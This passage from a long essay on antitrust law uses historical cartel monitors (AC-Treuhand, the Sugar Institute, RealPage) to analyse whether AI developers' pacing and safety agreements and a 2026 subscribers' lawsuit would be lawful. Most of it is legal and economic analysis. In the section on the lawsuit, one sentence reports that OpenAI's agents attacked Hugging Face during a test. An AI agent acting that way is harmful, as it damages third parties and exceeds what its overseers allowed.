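The Court also allowed the Commission to set AC-Treuhand's fines as lump sums. The firm had wanted the fines based on its fees, but the Court held that those fees would not reflect the economic importance of the cartels or the extent of the firm's part in them. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2015) called the judgment a landmark because the Court had never ruled on firms that facilitate cartels.

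Whether a monitor breaks the law depends on what it knows and intends, so the same office work can be lawful in one case and unlawful in another. AC-Treuhand or its predecessor Fides gathered statistics for two other industries with cartels, cartonboard and monochloroacetic acid, and sent aggregate figures back to the producers. Levenstein and Suslow report that the authorities found its actions in both industries legal. In organic peroxides, by contrast, it had also arbitrated the cartel's disputes.

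In Europe, if a pacing agreement between AI developers turned out to restrict competition unlawfully, an evaluator that had knowingly helped to enforce it could not rely on the defence that it builds no models.

### Associations that police their members

American sugar refiners and dressmakers set up associations to do their monitoring. The Sugar Institute, founded in December 1927, had fourteen member firms, which owned nearly all the cane sugar refining capacity in the United States. Genesove and Mullin's *Rules, Communication and Collusion* (2001) reconstructs its work from over 500 pages of notes by Louis Placé, vice president of a mid-sized refinery, who attended its weekly meetings in 1929 and 1930. Placé wrote the notes for about six colleagues and was extremely candid. At the later trial, he claimed that he regularly destroyed such notes once he had received the official minutes,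 which revealed much less.

Refiners already announced their prices publicly and often matched one another's cuts within minutes, so only a secret discount could win customers. The Institute never directly fixed prices or allotted market shares, but it made secret discounts harder to hide by standardising everything else about a sale. It banned quantity discounts and long-term contracts. It required a report on every sale of damaged sugar, because a refiner could ship good sugar to a favoured customer and invoice it as damaged. It also stopped refiners from using brokers who ran warehouses, since cheap storage could disguise a price cut. Someone usually found a new loophole as soon as the Institute closed one.

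The Sugar Institute had investigators who looked for breaches, and it audited the refiners. It gathered confidential figures from each firm and mostly gave back only industry totals. In one important exception, every refiner had to report how much sugar it had sold but not yet delivered, and the Institute circulated these figures weekly so that the others could see who might be letting customers take delivery late. Genesove and Mullin's companion chapter, *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange*, notes that a trade association has less power to audit its members than a company's head office has over its divisions. One refiner, Godchaux, withdrew its permission for audits in protest at a rival's breaches.

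The refiners also used the weekly meetings to hear accusations of cheating. In March 1929 one refiner accused another of secretly cutting its price by loading barges for free, and the two sides argued about what "free on board" meant. On another occasion an investigator produced an invoice that seemed to prove a sale by Godchaux to a forbidden broker in Detroit. Placé examined it after the meeting and decided that it was only part of Godchaux's bookkeeping, and the Institute told all the refiners about the error. According to Genesove and Mullin, accusers presented evidence instead of just retaliating because the breach might be an honest misunderstanding or a broker's mistake, and because a refiner that retaliated on its own might look like a cheat itself.

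Punishment was mild. A refiner caught in a single breach usually confessed, justified itself or blamed its broker, then stopped, and the others took no further action. If a breach continued or was open, the others typically copied it but went no further. When one firm lowered its rail freight charge to the cheaper barge rate, for example, its rivals did the same and left their other terms alone. A refiner threatened to have the whole code suspended only in the South, where many firms were breaking many rules at once. The refiners tolerated some cheating to avoid punishing innocent firms, whereas the firms in Green and Porter's model punish the innocent to deter all cheating.

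The refiners' brokers help explain this choice. A broker earned a commission on every sale, and so had a stronger incentive to cheat than the refiner did. Refiners would also have struggled to make brokers obey the code one week, fight a price war the next, and then return to the code.

Other cartels could also be patient with members who sold too much. In 1981, the German firm Hoechst began selling more sorbates (a group of food preservatives) than its cartel partners thought it was entitled to. They moved their autumn meeting forward instead of cutting prices.

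An agreement can do harm even when it is enforced gently, as the Institute's was. After the Institute's founding, the refiners' margin rose by 20 to 25 cents per hundred pounds of sugar, and their markup as a share of the price more than doubled. Customers also lost convenience. Large buyers in Buffalo preferred delivery by barge, but the Institute refused it even if they paid the higher rail rate, because barges made it too easy to hide discounts. The Justice Department had vetted the original code but later prosecuted, and in 1936 the Supreme Court outlawed most of the Institute's practices.

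The Fashion Originators' Guild of America was harsher. Its members made women's clothes and refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs, to stop other firms from copying them. The US Supreme Court described the system in its 1941 decision against the Guild. About 12,000 retailers had agreed to cooperate, more than half of them only because they would otherwise have lost their supplies. The Guild sent shoppers to examine the stores' stock, and its own tribunals decided whether a dress was a copy, with a right of appeal. It also audited its members' books and heavily fined any that sold to a boycotted store.

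The Guild said it was protecting designers against piracy. The Court replied that even if copying had been illegal in every state, manufacturers would not have been entitled to suppress it through a joint boycott. The Guild's private tribunals counted against it because they took over work that belongs to public authorities. Even if the tribunals treated the people who appeared before them fairly, shoppers who wanted cheaper dresses had no say. AI developers who set up their own body to punish unsafe rivals would have a more important purpose than the Guild, but could face the same objection.

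### How common monitors were, and whether their cartels lasted

Levenstein and Suslow studied 41 international cartels that the European Commission fined for price fixing or market division in the 1990s or 2000s. The vast majority systematically exchanged sales volumes, often every month. Over a quarter had active help from a trade association. Another fifth used an association's meetings only as cover and gathered just before or after the legitimate session. The lysine producers founded an association in order to collude.

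Hired outsiders were less common. Levenstein and Suslow describe them in five of the 41 cartels. Three used AC-Treuhand or Fides, and the plasterboard cartel brought in a consultant to monitor its data exchange. A respected retired executive coordinated the makers of insulated heating pipes, and the Danish producers among them exchanged auditors' certificates confirming their total sales. Harrington and Skrzypacz also mention auditors in the lysine and citric acid cartels, which brings the count to seven, or about one in six.

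It is harder to say whether these monitors made cartels last longer. In related statistical work, Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels with a sophisticated internal organisation were more likely to last, other things being equal, and parts of that organisation involved sharing information. This gives some support for monitoring in general but does not isolate the effect of an outside monitor. Simply comparing cartels with and without outside monitors could also mislead. Cartels often brought in a third party because their members did not trust one another, so those with outside monitors may have been the least stable to begin with.

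Some theorists suspect that frequent reports could even weaken a cartel, because a cheating member can quickly learn from them what it can get away with. Levenstein and Suslow found no sign that the cartels worried about this, and many went to great trouble to exchange figures more often.

This evidence has a selection problem because the Commission caught and fined all 41 cartels in the sample. An outside monitor creates contracts and minutes and is a potential witness, so cartels that use one may be easier to prosecute and therefore overrepresented. But a good monitor may also prevent the quarrels that lead members to confess, in which case the best-monitored cartels are missing from the sample. Nobody knows which effect is larger. *How Do Cartels Operate?* (Harrington 2006) also found that cartels relied more on monitoring sales than prices, but it drew on about 20 Commission decisions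 from the same period, so its agreement with the first study is only weak confirmation. The steel agreement of 1926 is more useful here because its terms survive in its written articles and it had the same combination of quotas, monthly figures and compensation.

These studies also lack a comparable sample of lawful bodies, a gap that matters more for telling protective monitors from collusive ones. Suppose that 5 of 100 industry associations hide a cartel, and that 4 of those 5 collect every member's monthly sales, as do 19 of the other 95. The practice would be four times as common among associations that hide a cartel, but only 4 of the 23 associations that follow it would be hiding one.

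### The profile of a collusive monitor

| Agreement | Who observed | What they recorded | How they corrected deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lysine | An executive of one member; auditors | Each firm's monthly sales | Over-sellers bought from under-sellers |
| Citric acid | An executive of one member; Swiss auditors | Each firm's monthly sales | Over-sellers bought from under-sellers the next year |
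| Organic peroxides | AC-Treuhand | Each firm's sales by country | Mediation and compensation |
| Heat stabilisers | AC-Treuhand | Sales data | Mediation |
| Sugar Institute | Investigators, auditors and rival refiners | Terms of sale, damaged sugar, late deliveries | Usually a hearing and a halt; otherwise matching |
| Fashion Originators' Guild | Shoppers and auditors | Copies in shops, members' sales | Fines on members, boycotts of shops |

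In the lysine and citric acid cartels, each firm learned what every other had sold. Firms can exchange such data without going through the official monitor. In the zinc phosphate industry, a trade association collected monthly sales figures from five producers and legitimately sent back only the total. The five then met and shared their individual figures to check that everyone had kept to the agreed shares. The Sugar Institute largely did without this kind of exchange because it could look for discounts directly.

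Secrecy towards customers is also common, but not universal. A lysine buyer could not know that a producer had a quota, or that the producer's purchases from a rival were a penalty. The Sugar Institute, however, published its code, and the Guild needed shops to know about its boycott. Neither was completely open. The sugar refiners, for example, had an understanding, "not to be announced to the trade", that everyone could deliver as late as the slowest firm. So publishing the rules does not make an agreement innocent, although a monitor that has to hide its existence from customers is suspicious.

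Compensation for lost market share is the clearest sign of collusion among these features. Harrington and Skrzypacz list it in the cartels for lysine, citric acid, vitamins, organic peroxides and several other chemicals. The Sugar Institute, which had no easy way to move sales between refiners, did not use it. A safety body has good reason to penalise a company that skips a test, but little reason to pay that company's rivals for the customers they lost. Developers might defend such payments as a way to take back the advantage gained from a hidden training run. That defence would be much weaker if a developer also had to pay after gaining customers with a model that had passed every test.

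The rest of a collusive monitor's work is hard to distinguish from a lawful monitor's. Ordinary trade associations and standards bodies also hold regular meetings, gather confidential figures, audit members on site and settle disputes. AC-Treuhand sold many of the same services to legitimate clients as it did to cartels.

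## What the agreement restrains

Since a monitor's daily work rarely shows whom it serves, it makes sense to look at the promise it enforces. AI developers who want to reduce danger can promise one another three quite different things:

- A safety duty is something every company must do, in whatever way it chooses. Guarding model weights is one example, and letting outside evaluators in is another.
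- A release condition is something a model must pass before its developer may sell it or build on it. The checkpoints that Holland & Knight describe are of this kind, for example one for models that can exploit software vulnerabilities by themselves.
- A pace limit restricts how fast, how much or with what resources a company develops AI, whatever the state of its safety work. A cap on computing power, a six-month pause and a ceiling on research spending all belong here.

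Shared commitments differ in what a company can still gain by doing better than its rivals. Developers with a duty to guard their model weights still compete on everything else and can compete on security too. Under a release condition, the developer whose model passes first sells first, so safety work earns some of the reward that would otherwise go to haste. Under a pace limit, a developer with excellent safeguards waits as long as one with none.

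Pace limits may still be necessary. A release condition protects no one if nobody knows how to write a test that a dangerous model would fail. And if the speed of development is itself the danger, for example because AI systems improve their successors faster than people can inspect them, only a pace limit addresses it directly. But because a pace limit always restrains competition and does not always protect outsiders, its defenders have more to prove than defenders of a release condition do.

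The categories also overlap. For example, a test that no model can pass has the same effect as a pause. Competitors who discuss a safety duty can agree on a floor, which leaves each of them free to do more, or on a ceiling, which stops them from competing on safety. Either can be called safety cooperation, and authorities have twice accused carmakers of agreeing on a ceiling.

### Two agreements with equal profits

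Suppose four developers can sign either of two agreements. Both earn them 20 more than competing would, and both leave their users 10 worse off because new models arrive later. Under the Safeguard Pact, the developers use the delay to make their models refuse to help with biological weapons, which cuts the expected harm to outsiders by 50. Under the Idle Pact, they do nothing with the delay, and the expected harm stays the same.

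| | Safeguard Pact | Idle Pact |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' gain | 20 | 20 |
| Users' loss | 10 | 10 |
| Cut in expected harm to outsiders | 50 | 0 |
| Net effect on everyone outside the agreement | +40 | −10 |

The developers' financial accounts look the same under the Safeguard Pact and the Idle Pact, even though monitoring the first is protective and monitoring the second is collusive. A loss can also be misleading, since companies can lose money on an agreement that protects nobody.

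Stated motive is no better a guide, although the public argument has been largely about motive. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called the developers' request for an antitrust exemption a pretext for building a cartel. The administration seems to share that suspicion, judging by the headline of Koenig (2026), *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thought that caution ahead of a stock market listing could also play a part. All of them could be right, since an executive can sincerely fear a catastrophe and also welcome a rest from competition. Neither feeling shows whether anyone uses the delay to build a safeguard.

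A monitor can enforce only the commitments it measures. If it records only release dates, it enforces the part of the agreement that benefits the developers financially. To enforce the part that benefits everyone else, it would also have to test whether the models now refuse to help with weapons.

The figure of 50 is uncertain. It could represent a harm of 5,000 whose probability falls from 3 per cent to 2 per cent. If the probability fell by only a fifth of a percentage point, the benefit would be 10 and the Safeguard Pact would break even for outsiders. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe that precisely, so people who agree on every other fact may still classify the same agreement differently. They can at least ask the developers who made it to name the harm, explain how the restraint reduces it, and show that the restraint goes no further than this explanation requires.

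### Why a US court may not do the sum

An economist would compare the users' 10 with the outsiders' 50, but a US court generally would not, mainly because of the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society's ethics code forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that bidding on price would lead to cheap and dangerous designs. The Court called this defence a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" (Felstead, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026).

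The Court held that Congress had already chosen competition, so defendants cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. It did not find that the engineers were wrong about safety. The holding applies even under the rule of reason, which counts only benefits to competition, and a lower chance of a bridge collapse or an engineered epidemic is not obviously such a benefit. The Safeguard Pact could therefore lose in court despite the 40 it brings outsiders.

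Holland & Knight also cite a 1990 case against trial lawyers in Washington, DC, who had refused new court-appointed clients until the city raised their fees. Better pay might well have improved the defence of poor people, but the Supreme Court applied the per se rule and would not consider that benefit. In a 1963 bank merger case, the Court refused to let gains to competition in one market offset losses in another. A pacing agreement faces an extreme form of this difficulty, because AI subscribers bear the losses while most of the benefit goes to people who may never have used a chatbot.

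Courts have a sensible reason for this strictness. Almost any cartel could hire an expert to describe a danger that its restraint averts, and judges are badly placed to estimate such dangers. But the rule also defeats some agreements like the Safeguard Pact, along with the many like the Idle Pact. It is easier to defend if Congress will legalise the good ones.

In the engineers' case, the Court still accepted that professional rules can regulate and promote competition, and that a court may weigh such rules under the rule of reason. The society could have addressed the danger directly by requiring every design to meet a standard of strength. Instead, it suppressed price comparison in the hope that this would make designs safer.

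EU law comes closer to weighing an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. An agreement that restricts competition can be lawful if it brings real benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. In 1999 the European Commission used this provision to approve a joint promise by nearly all of Europe's washing machine makers to stop producing and importing their least energy-efficient models. Some machines would cost more, but buyers would recover the difference through lower electricity bills, and the Commission estimated the benefit to society at over seven times the extra purchase cost. The promise was a kind of release condition that left each maker free to meet the efficiency standard in its own way and to compete to exceed it.

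Even so, the Commission's current guidelines require the benefits that reach the product's own consumers to compensate them for what they lose, however much other people gain. If AI users received a fifth of the 50 in the example, the 10 would just cover their loss.

### Smog, diesel exhaust and coal

In 1955 the main American carmakers agreed, through their trade association, to share patents on pollution controls without royalties. Los Angeles had severe smog, and the agreement appeared to serve the public. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors, alleging that they had used the joint programme to avoid competing over pollution controls and had agreed that no company would install a device before the others did.

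The timing is the most damaging evidence against the carmakers. In 1964 they told California that exhaust controls could not be ready before the 1967 models. That summer the state approved four devices from outside manufacturers, and under state law this approval made exhaust controls compulsory a year earlier, on the 1966 models. The carmakers then announced that they could fit their own devices in time after all.

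The case ended in the autumn of 1969 with a consent decree, a court order that the parties accept without a trial. The carmakers admitted nothing, and no court tested the allegations. The decree barred them from agreeing to hold back pollution controls and made them license their patents free of charge. If the government was right, the carmakers' agreement had harmed outsiders by giving buyers less choice and keeping the air dirtier for longer.

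In the second case, the European Commission did reach findings, and in July 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million. It spared Daimler because Daimler had revealed the cartel. Diesel cars can clean their exhaust by injecting a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, that converts nitrogen oxides into harmless substances. The companies' engineers met regularly to develop this technology. For over five years, from 2009 to 2014, the companies also had an understanding on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should run between refills. This limited how much solution a car could use, and so how thoroughly it could clean its exhaust. The companies knew they could clean exhaust better than the law required, and assured one another that they would not try to do so.

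The Commission saw no competition problem in a common design for the filler neck, shared quality standards for the fluid, or joint work on software for dosing it. Each company could still build a cleaner car with those in place. The offence was the ceiling on performance, and this was the Commission's first cartel decision based solely on a restriction of technical development.

AI developers could make the same mistake with a shared testing standard. Suppose each company promises to run ten safety tests, and they privately agree that none will make the others look bad by running an eleventh. A monitor that checks only for the ten would report perfect compliance. According to Clubic, Roger Alford, a former senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, warned that developers who agreed not to deploy safety measures could face a charge of fixing quality, which means agreeing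 not to improve their products.

Coal is harder to judge. Several investor groups, including the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative and Climate Action 100+, have promised to work towards net-zero greenhouse gas emissions. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, three of the world's largest asset managers. Together they held around 30 per cent of the coal producer Peabody and about a third of its rival Arch. The states alleged that the asset managers had used their shareholdings in competing coal companies, along with their climate commitments, to press those companies to produce less. They said that electricity customers then paid more and the asset managers profited from higher coal prices.

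The asset managers denied the allegations, saying that they had never agreed to reduce anyone's output and that they made their decisions independently. Vanguard had left the asset managers' initiative in 2022 and never joined Climate Action 100+. In August 2025 a federal judge in Texas allowed most of the claims to proceed, but at that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and does not decide whether they are.

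The carmakers could not plausibly argue that dirtier exhaust helped the public. Restricting coal output, however, could itself protect people, because coal that stays in the ground causes no emissions. The same events (less coal, higher prices, higher profits) fit a protective agreement and a collusive one equally well. Telling them apart requires knowing how much less coal the world burned. If other mines made up the difference, electricity customers paid more without any cut in emissions. A pacing agreement that left out several strong developers would have the same weakness.

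### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay on pacing, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they seek triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, depends on three premises.

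The plaintiffs first have to show that there was an agreement. They rely entirely on executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer, and the supportive replies that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind posted the same day as acceptances. They say the deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The confirmation came three days after the essay, when OpenAI's policy chief Chris Lehane said that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

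The plaintiffs also rely on the July statement in which AI workers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They present Amodei's cautious remarks about an antitrust waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating.

The reply is that parallel public statements are not an agreement. Companies may watch and match one another, even on price, without violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act, as long as they have not committed to a common plan. Since a 2007 Supreme Court decision, plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest such a commitment, not just similar conduct. In his post, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reproduces, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" but promised only to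 admit independent evaluators, a safety duty that does not limit pace.

A company that pauses by itself has not made an agreement with its rivals. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI then paused some of its training, according to Holland & Knight. The attack gave it an obvious reason to pause, whatever its rivals were planning.

Hiring the same evaluator would also not be enough to bring several developers under antitrust scrutiny. Mondaq's *Antitrust And AI* discusses *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a case about hotels that used the same pricing software. In August 2025 the federal appeals court for the western states, whose rulings bind the California court, ruled that the hotels' choice of a common supplier, followed by higher prices, was not enough for antitrust scrutiny. The software drew largely on public data, and the hotels were free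 to ignore its recommendations. The case would give less support to an evaluator that pooled developers' secrets or gave orders that all of them had to follow.

The weeks of private talks are more awkward for the companies than the posts, because competitors can reach an agreement without writing it down. If the case gets far enough for the plaintiffs to demand internal documents, they may learn whether the talks were more about safety cooperation than about a slowdown. On the public evidence, this premise looks like the weakest of the three.

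The plaintiffs' next premise is that the agreement reduces what subscribers get for their money. They argue that a deal to make progress "slower than competition would otherwise produce" is bad for consumers. This is reasonable as a general claim about markets, but they need to show that the agreement actually slowed progress. *Gibson* requires a causal link between the agreement and a restraint in the market, and a public call for slower progress does not itself delay any model.

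If the court applied the per se rule, the plaintiffs would not have to prove wider market effects, but they would still have to show their own loss. That would mean estimating when better models would otherwise have appeared and what earlier access was worth. Suppose a delay reduced the value of a $20 monthly subscription by $2 a month for three months. Each subscriber would have lost $6 and could claim three times that, or $18. Claims from millions of subscribers would add up to a large sum.

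The companies can also reply that safety is part of what subscribers pay for. Mark Zuckerberg, who did not endorse the joint call, said that refusing to sell faster cars until they are safe is different from giving up on better cars. But he was arguing that each company already has a strong incentive to fix its own models because nobody will buy a dangerous product, which would make an agreement unnecessary. His argument is much weaker for harm to people who are not customers, such as the victims of a cyberattack that a paying user carries out using a model.

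Finally, the plaintiffs contend that safety is no defence. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is close to the holding against the engineers. They do not claim the companies' fears are fake. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. But they also dispute the safety benefit, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that private deals between profit-seeking companies would make a loss of control over AI more likely.

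The most developed reply to this premise uses the doctrine of ancillary restraints. Under the rule of reason, a court may accept a restriction between competitors if it is subordinate to a legitimate joint project and reasonably necessary to it. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that the doctrine protects agreements that prevent catastrophe and that such agreements increase output. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise thinks developers have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Felstead is less confident, but allows that a court might be more lenient if the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people outside any transaction.

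Whether the doctrine helps depends on what the developers restrained. A promise not to release a model until a joint test is over serves that test, but a bare promise to slow down has no joint project to serve. Bergmayer thinks the developers limited their options by talking about slowing down, when they could have presented shared safety protocols as the aim and slower releases as a side effect. But better wording would not save an agreement that in substance only delayed releases. This premise is therefore strong against a pace limit and considerably weaker against a release condition. It hardly matters against a safety duty, because the plaintiffs would struggle to find a restraint that needs defending.

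The court has so far dealt with procedure. SpaceXAI asked to separate its case from the other defendants' and to move it to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a court. The plaintiffs opposed both requests on 27 October, as Koenig (2026) reports in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*. By 16 November the judge had refused the separation, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026) in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. That ruling does not decide whether there was an agreement or whether it was lawful, and the class of subscribers was still only proposed.

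### Which pacing agreements might be lawful

Felstead considers versions of Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme, in which a failed test leads developers to stop work on similar models. The legal risk rises with the strength of the commitment. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement to challenge, but if all of them sign a formal agreement to pause, a court may apply the per se rule.

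In an intermediate version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. Felstead finds this more defensible, but it may not be enough, because one company's failed test still keeps another company's product off the market, much as a direct agreement between them would.

| Arrangement | What it restrains | Likely position in US law |
|---|---|---|
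| One developer pauses by itself | Only its own work | No agreement, so little risk |
| Each developer admits evaluators | Neither output nor timing | Low risk, if rivals' secrets stay separate |
| Separate contracts with one auditor who can order pauses | Release after a failed test | More defensible than a formal pact, but uncertain |
| Joint release condition | Release of models that fail | Uncertain; stronger as part of joint safety work |
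| Joint cap on computing power, or a pause of fixed length | Output and pace | High risk of condemnation under the per se rule |

No court has ruled on any of these for AI, so the last column is informed guesswork. Even a good chance of winning may not reassure a developer's lawyers, because the company could spend years in court defending an agreement that turned out to be lawful. Felstead lists other risks, including triple damages, follow-on class actions, and suits by state attorneys general, who can sue whatever the federal authorities decide.

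Monitoring makes the legal problem worse because the commitments, notices, checks and penalties that keep developers to a pause also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A vague understanding that nobody checks carries less legal risk but does little for the public. Developers can avoid this conflict most easily when the monitored promise does not limit output. Holland & Knight point out that embedding evaluators does not require competitors to coordinate.

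### Until it works, or for six months

A delay to a release can be conditional, ending when a particular safeguard works, or fixed, ending after a set period, such as six months, whatever has happened by then. The 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training proposed a fixed delay, and no developer followed it. Alaga and Schuett's scheme is conditional, because work resumes once the model meets set safety thresholds.

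Suppose each month of delay deprives users of 2 units of benefit, and releasing the model without the safeguard causes 50 units of expected harm. Nobody knows whether the safeguard will take two months or ten, and the two are equally likely.

| | Ready after 2 months | Ready after 10 months | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional delay: cost to users | 4 | 20 | 12 |
| Conditional delay: harm avoided | 50 | 50 | 50 |
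| Fixed delay: cost to users | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed delay: harm avoided | 50 | 0 | 25 |

Both delays last six months on average, and users lose the same amount under each. The conditional delay leaves outsiders 38 better off, but the fixed delay only 13, because its length doesn't depend on when the safeguard is ready. If the safeguard is early, the last four months of the fixed delay protect nobody, and if it is late, the developers release a dangerous model when the six months end. The example favours the fixed delay by assuming that developers work equally hard under both. In practice, a developer has much more reason to hurry if it can sell as soon as its safeguard works than if it must wait six months anyway.

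The alleged smog agreement fails this test badly. By the government's account, the carmakers held to an agreed date and moved it when other firms produced working devices.

A conditional delay can still hide collusion if the developers profit from waiting and also decide whether the safeguard works. They could raise the standard each time a model came close to meeting it, turning a release condition into an indefinite limit on pace. A fixed delay at least ends on a known date. Developers could combine the two by writing the test down in advance, giving the decision to someone who gains nothing from the delay, and setting a final date after which only a public authority could extend the delay.

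The agreement's effect also depends on whether each developer can release once its own safeguard works or must wait until everyone's does. If one developer is ready after two months and another after ten, a joint wait delays the faster developer's customers by eight months, and that developer gains nothing from finishing its safety work sooner. A joint wait makes sense only when a danger found in one model probably exists in the others too. Even then, a developer should be able to resume by showing that its own model doesn't have the danger.

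Some fixed delays are still protective. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it. If a new model could find thousands of such flaws, its developer might hold it back for 90 days while the affected companies made their repairs. Those repairs would provide the protection, so a fixed period could be reasonable even though the model never changed. The developers would need to explain why they chose 90 days rather than 300, and show that the repairs were under way.

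## What information passes, and to whom

To check a limit on computing power or a condition for release, a monitor needs each developer to share information that it hides from the others. The monitor can then pass information to rival developers and to the public.

Collusion usually depends on what the monitor tells rivals. If an auditor shares each firm's prices with the others, the firms can match them, predict what their rivals will do, and notice when one of them undercuts the rest. They cannot do this if the auditor keeps the prices confidential. Publication is generally safer than sharing prices only among rivals, because customers get the same information and can use it to find a better offer.

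### Two trade associations

The US Supreme Court drew this distinction in two cases about the wood industry. *American Column & Lumber Co. v. United States* (1921) concerned 365 producers who together cut about a third of the country's hardwood. Each sent its trade association daily copies of its invoices and monthly figures for output and stock. The association circulated reports listing the price and buyer for individual sales. It also asked members how much they expected to produce in the coming months, and its statistics manager repeatedly warned them against producing too much.

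The scheme set no prices or quotas, but the majority still found it illegal, reasoning that genuine competitors do not give their rivals such detailed accounts of their business. Justice Brandeis dissented, pointing out that the association's meetings were open and that it sent copies of every report to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. The majority gave more weight to the fact that the reports went to sellers and not to buyers.

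Four years later, in *Maple Flooring Manufacturers' Association v. United States*, the Court approved a scheme whose members had a much larger share of their market. The 22 firms made about 70 per cent of the country's maple, beech and birch flooring. They too reported their sales, prices and stocks, but their association sent back summaries of past transactions that did not identify individual firms, and trade journals published the figures.

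The flooring scheme could have done harm, because the association also gave its members average costs and a booklet of freight rates, from which they could all have calculated the same delivered price. The government lost because it could not show that they had done so, and three justices dissented. Even so, the two associations collected much the same information and differed mainly in what they sent back. The lawful part of AC-Treuhand's statistical work also returned only aggregates.

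### Age, aggregation, identity and access

Courts have since refined the comparison. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a case about oil companies that exchanged salary data, a federal appeals court asked how current the information was, how specific, and whether the public could get it. The European Commission's horizontal guidelines of 2023, which explain how EU competition law applies to cooperation between rivals, use similar factors:

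- **Age:** Plans are more sensitive than history. The guidelines set no universal age at which data becomes harmless, because that depends on how quickly it goes stale in the industry concerned.
- **Aggregation:** An industry total reveals less than a list of each firm's figures. In a very tight and stable oligopoly, however, even a total can show that somebody has broken an agreement.
- **Identification:** Removing names does not help if readers can work out whose figures they are. If two firms learn that together they sold 30 units, the one that sold 18 knows that the other sold 12.
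- **Public availability:** Information counts as genuinely public only if competitors and customers can get it equally easily. A report that customers could obtain only with great effort doesn't qualify.

A 1996 American policy for health care, which other industries also relied on, set conditions under which a survey was normally safe from antitrust challenge. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and each published figure had to combine data from at least five firms, with none contributing more than a quarter. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew the policy in 2023, partly because modern software can extract useful predictions from old or aggregated data.

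### RealPage and the recommended rent

An intermediary can also pass information between rivals without showing them any data. RealPage is the largest provider of software that recommends rents to American landlords. The government sued it in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants in January 2025. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the proposed settlement, two of RealPage's products used confidential data from competing landlords, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts.

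Each landlord had its own contract with RealPage and received its own rent recommendations. Those recommendations already reflected rivals' leases, so a landlord did not need to see the leases themselves. This is a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which competitors coordinate through a common intermediary rather than directly.

RealPage also did some of a monitor's work. The government's complaint alleged that the company tracked how often landlords adopted its recommended rents and that its pricing advisers pressed them to do so. Landlords could set the software to accept recommendations automatically. The software would not recommend a rent below a floor based on competitors' data, but it could go above the corresponding ceiling. RealPage hosted meetings where landlords discussed pricing strategy.

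Prosecutors said one landlord began raising rents within a week of adopting RealPage's software and had raised them by more than 25 per cent within 11 months, ProPublica reported. This does not show how rents would have changed without the software, and RealPage's lawyer said the company's use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

The settlement proposed on 24 November 2025 restricts what RealPage can pass on:

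- When the software calculates a rent, it may not use competitors' non-public data, apart from narrow exceptions.
- RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from an active lease. Twelve months is the most common length of a lease, and only about 7 per cent run longer.
- The existing models may distinguish between states but not between local markets. New models trained on competitors' non-public data may not distinguish between places within the country at all.
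- RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting its recommendations, and the software must be as free to go below the price floor as above the ceiling.

The settlement also provides for a monitor, whom the Justice Department selects and RealPage pays. The monitor can interview employees, collect documents and examine how RealPage uses confidential data, and reports to the government, not to landlords. The term is three years, and the government can extend it by up to 18 months.

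A federal judge in North Carolina has since approved the settlement (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported 19 May 2026). It lasts seven years, although the government can end it after four. Because RealPage settled, no court has decided in the government's case whether it broke the law. Some landlords have settled too. One of them, LivCor, agreed to pay nine states $7 million (MLex, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*, 2026).

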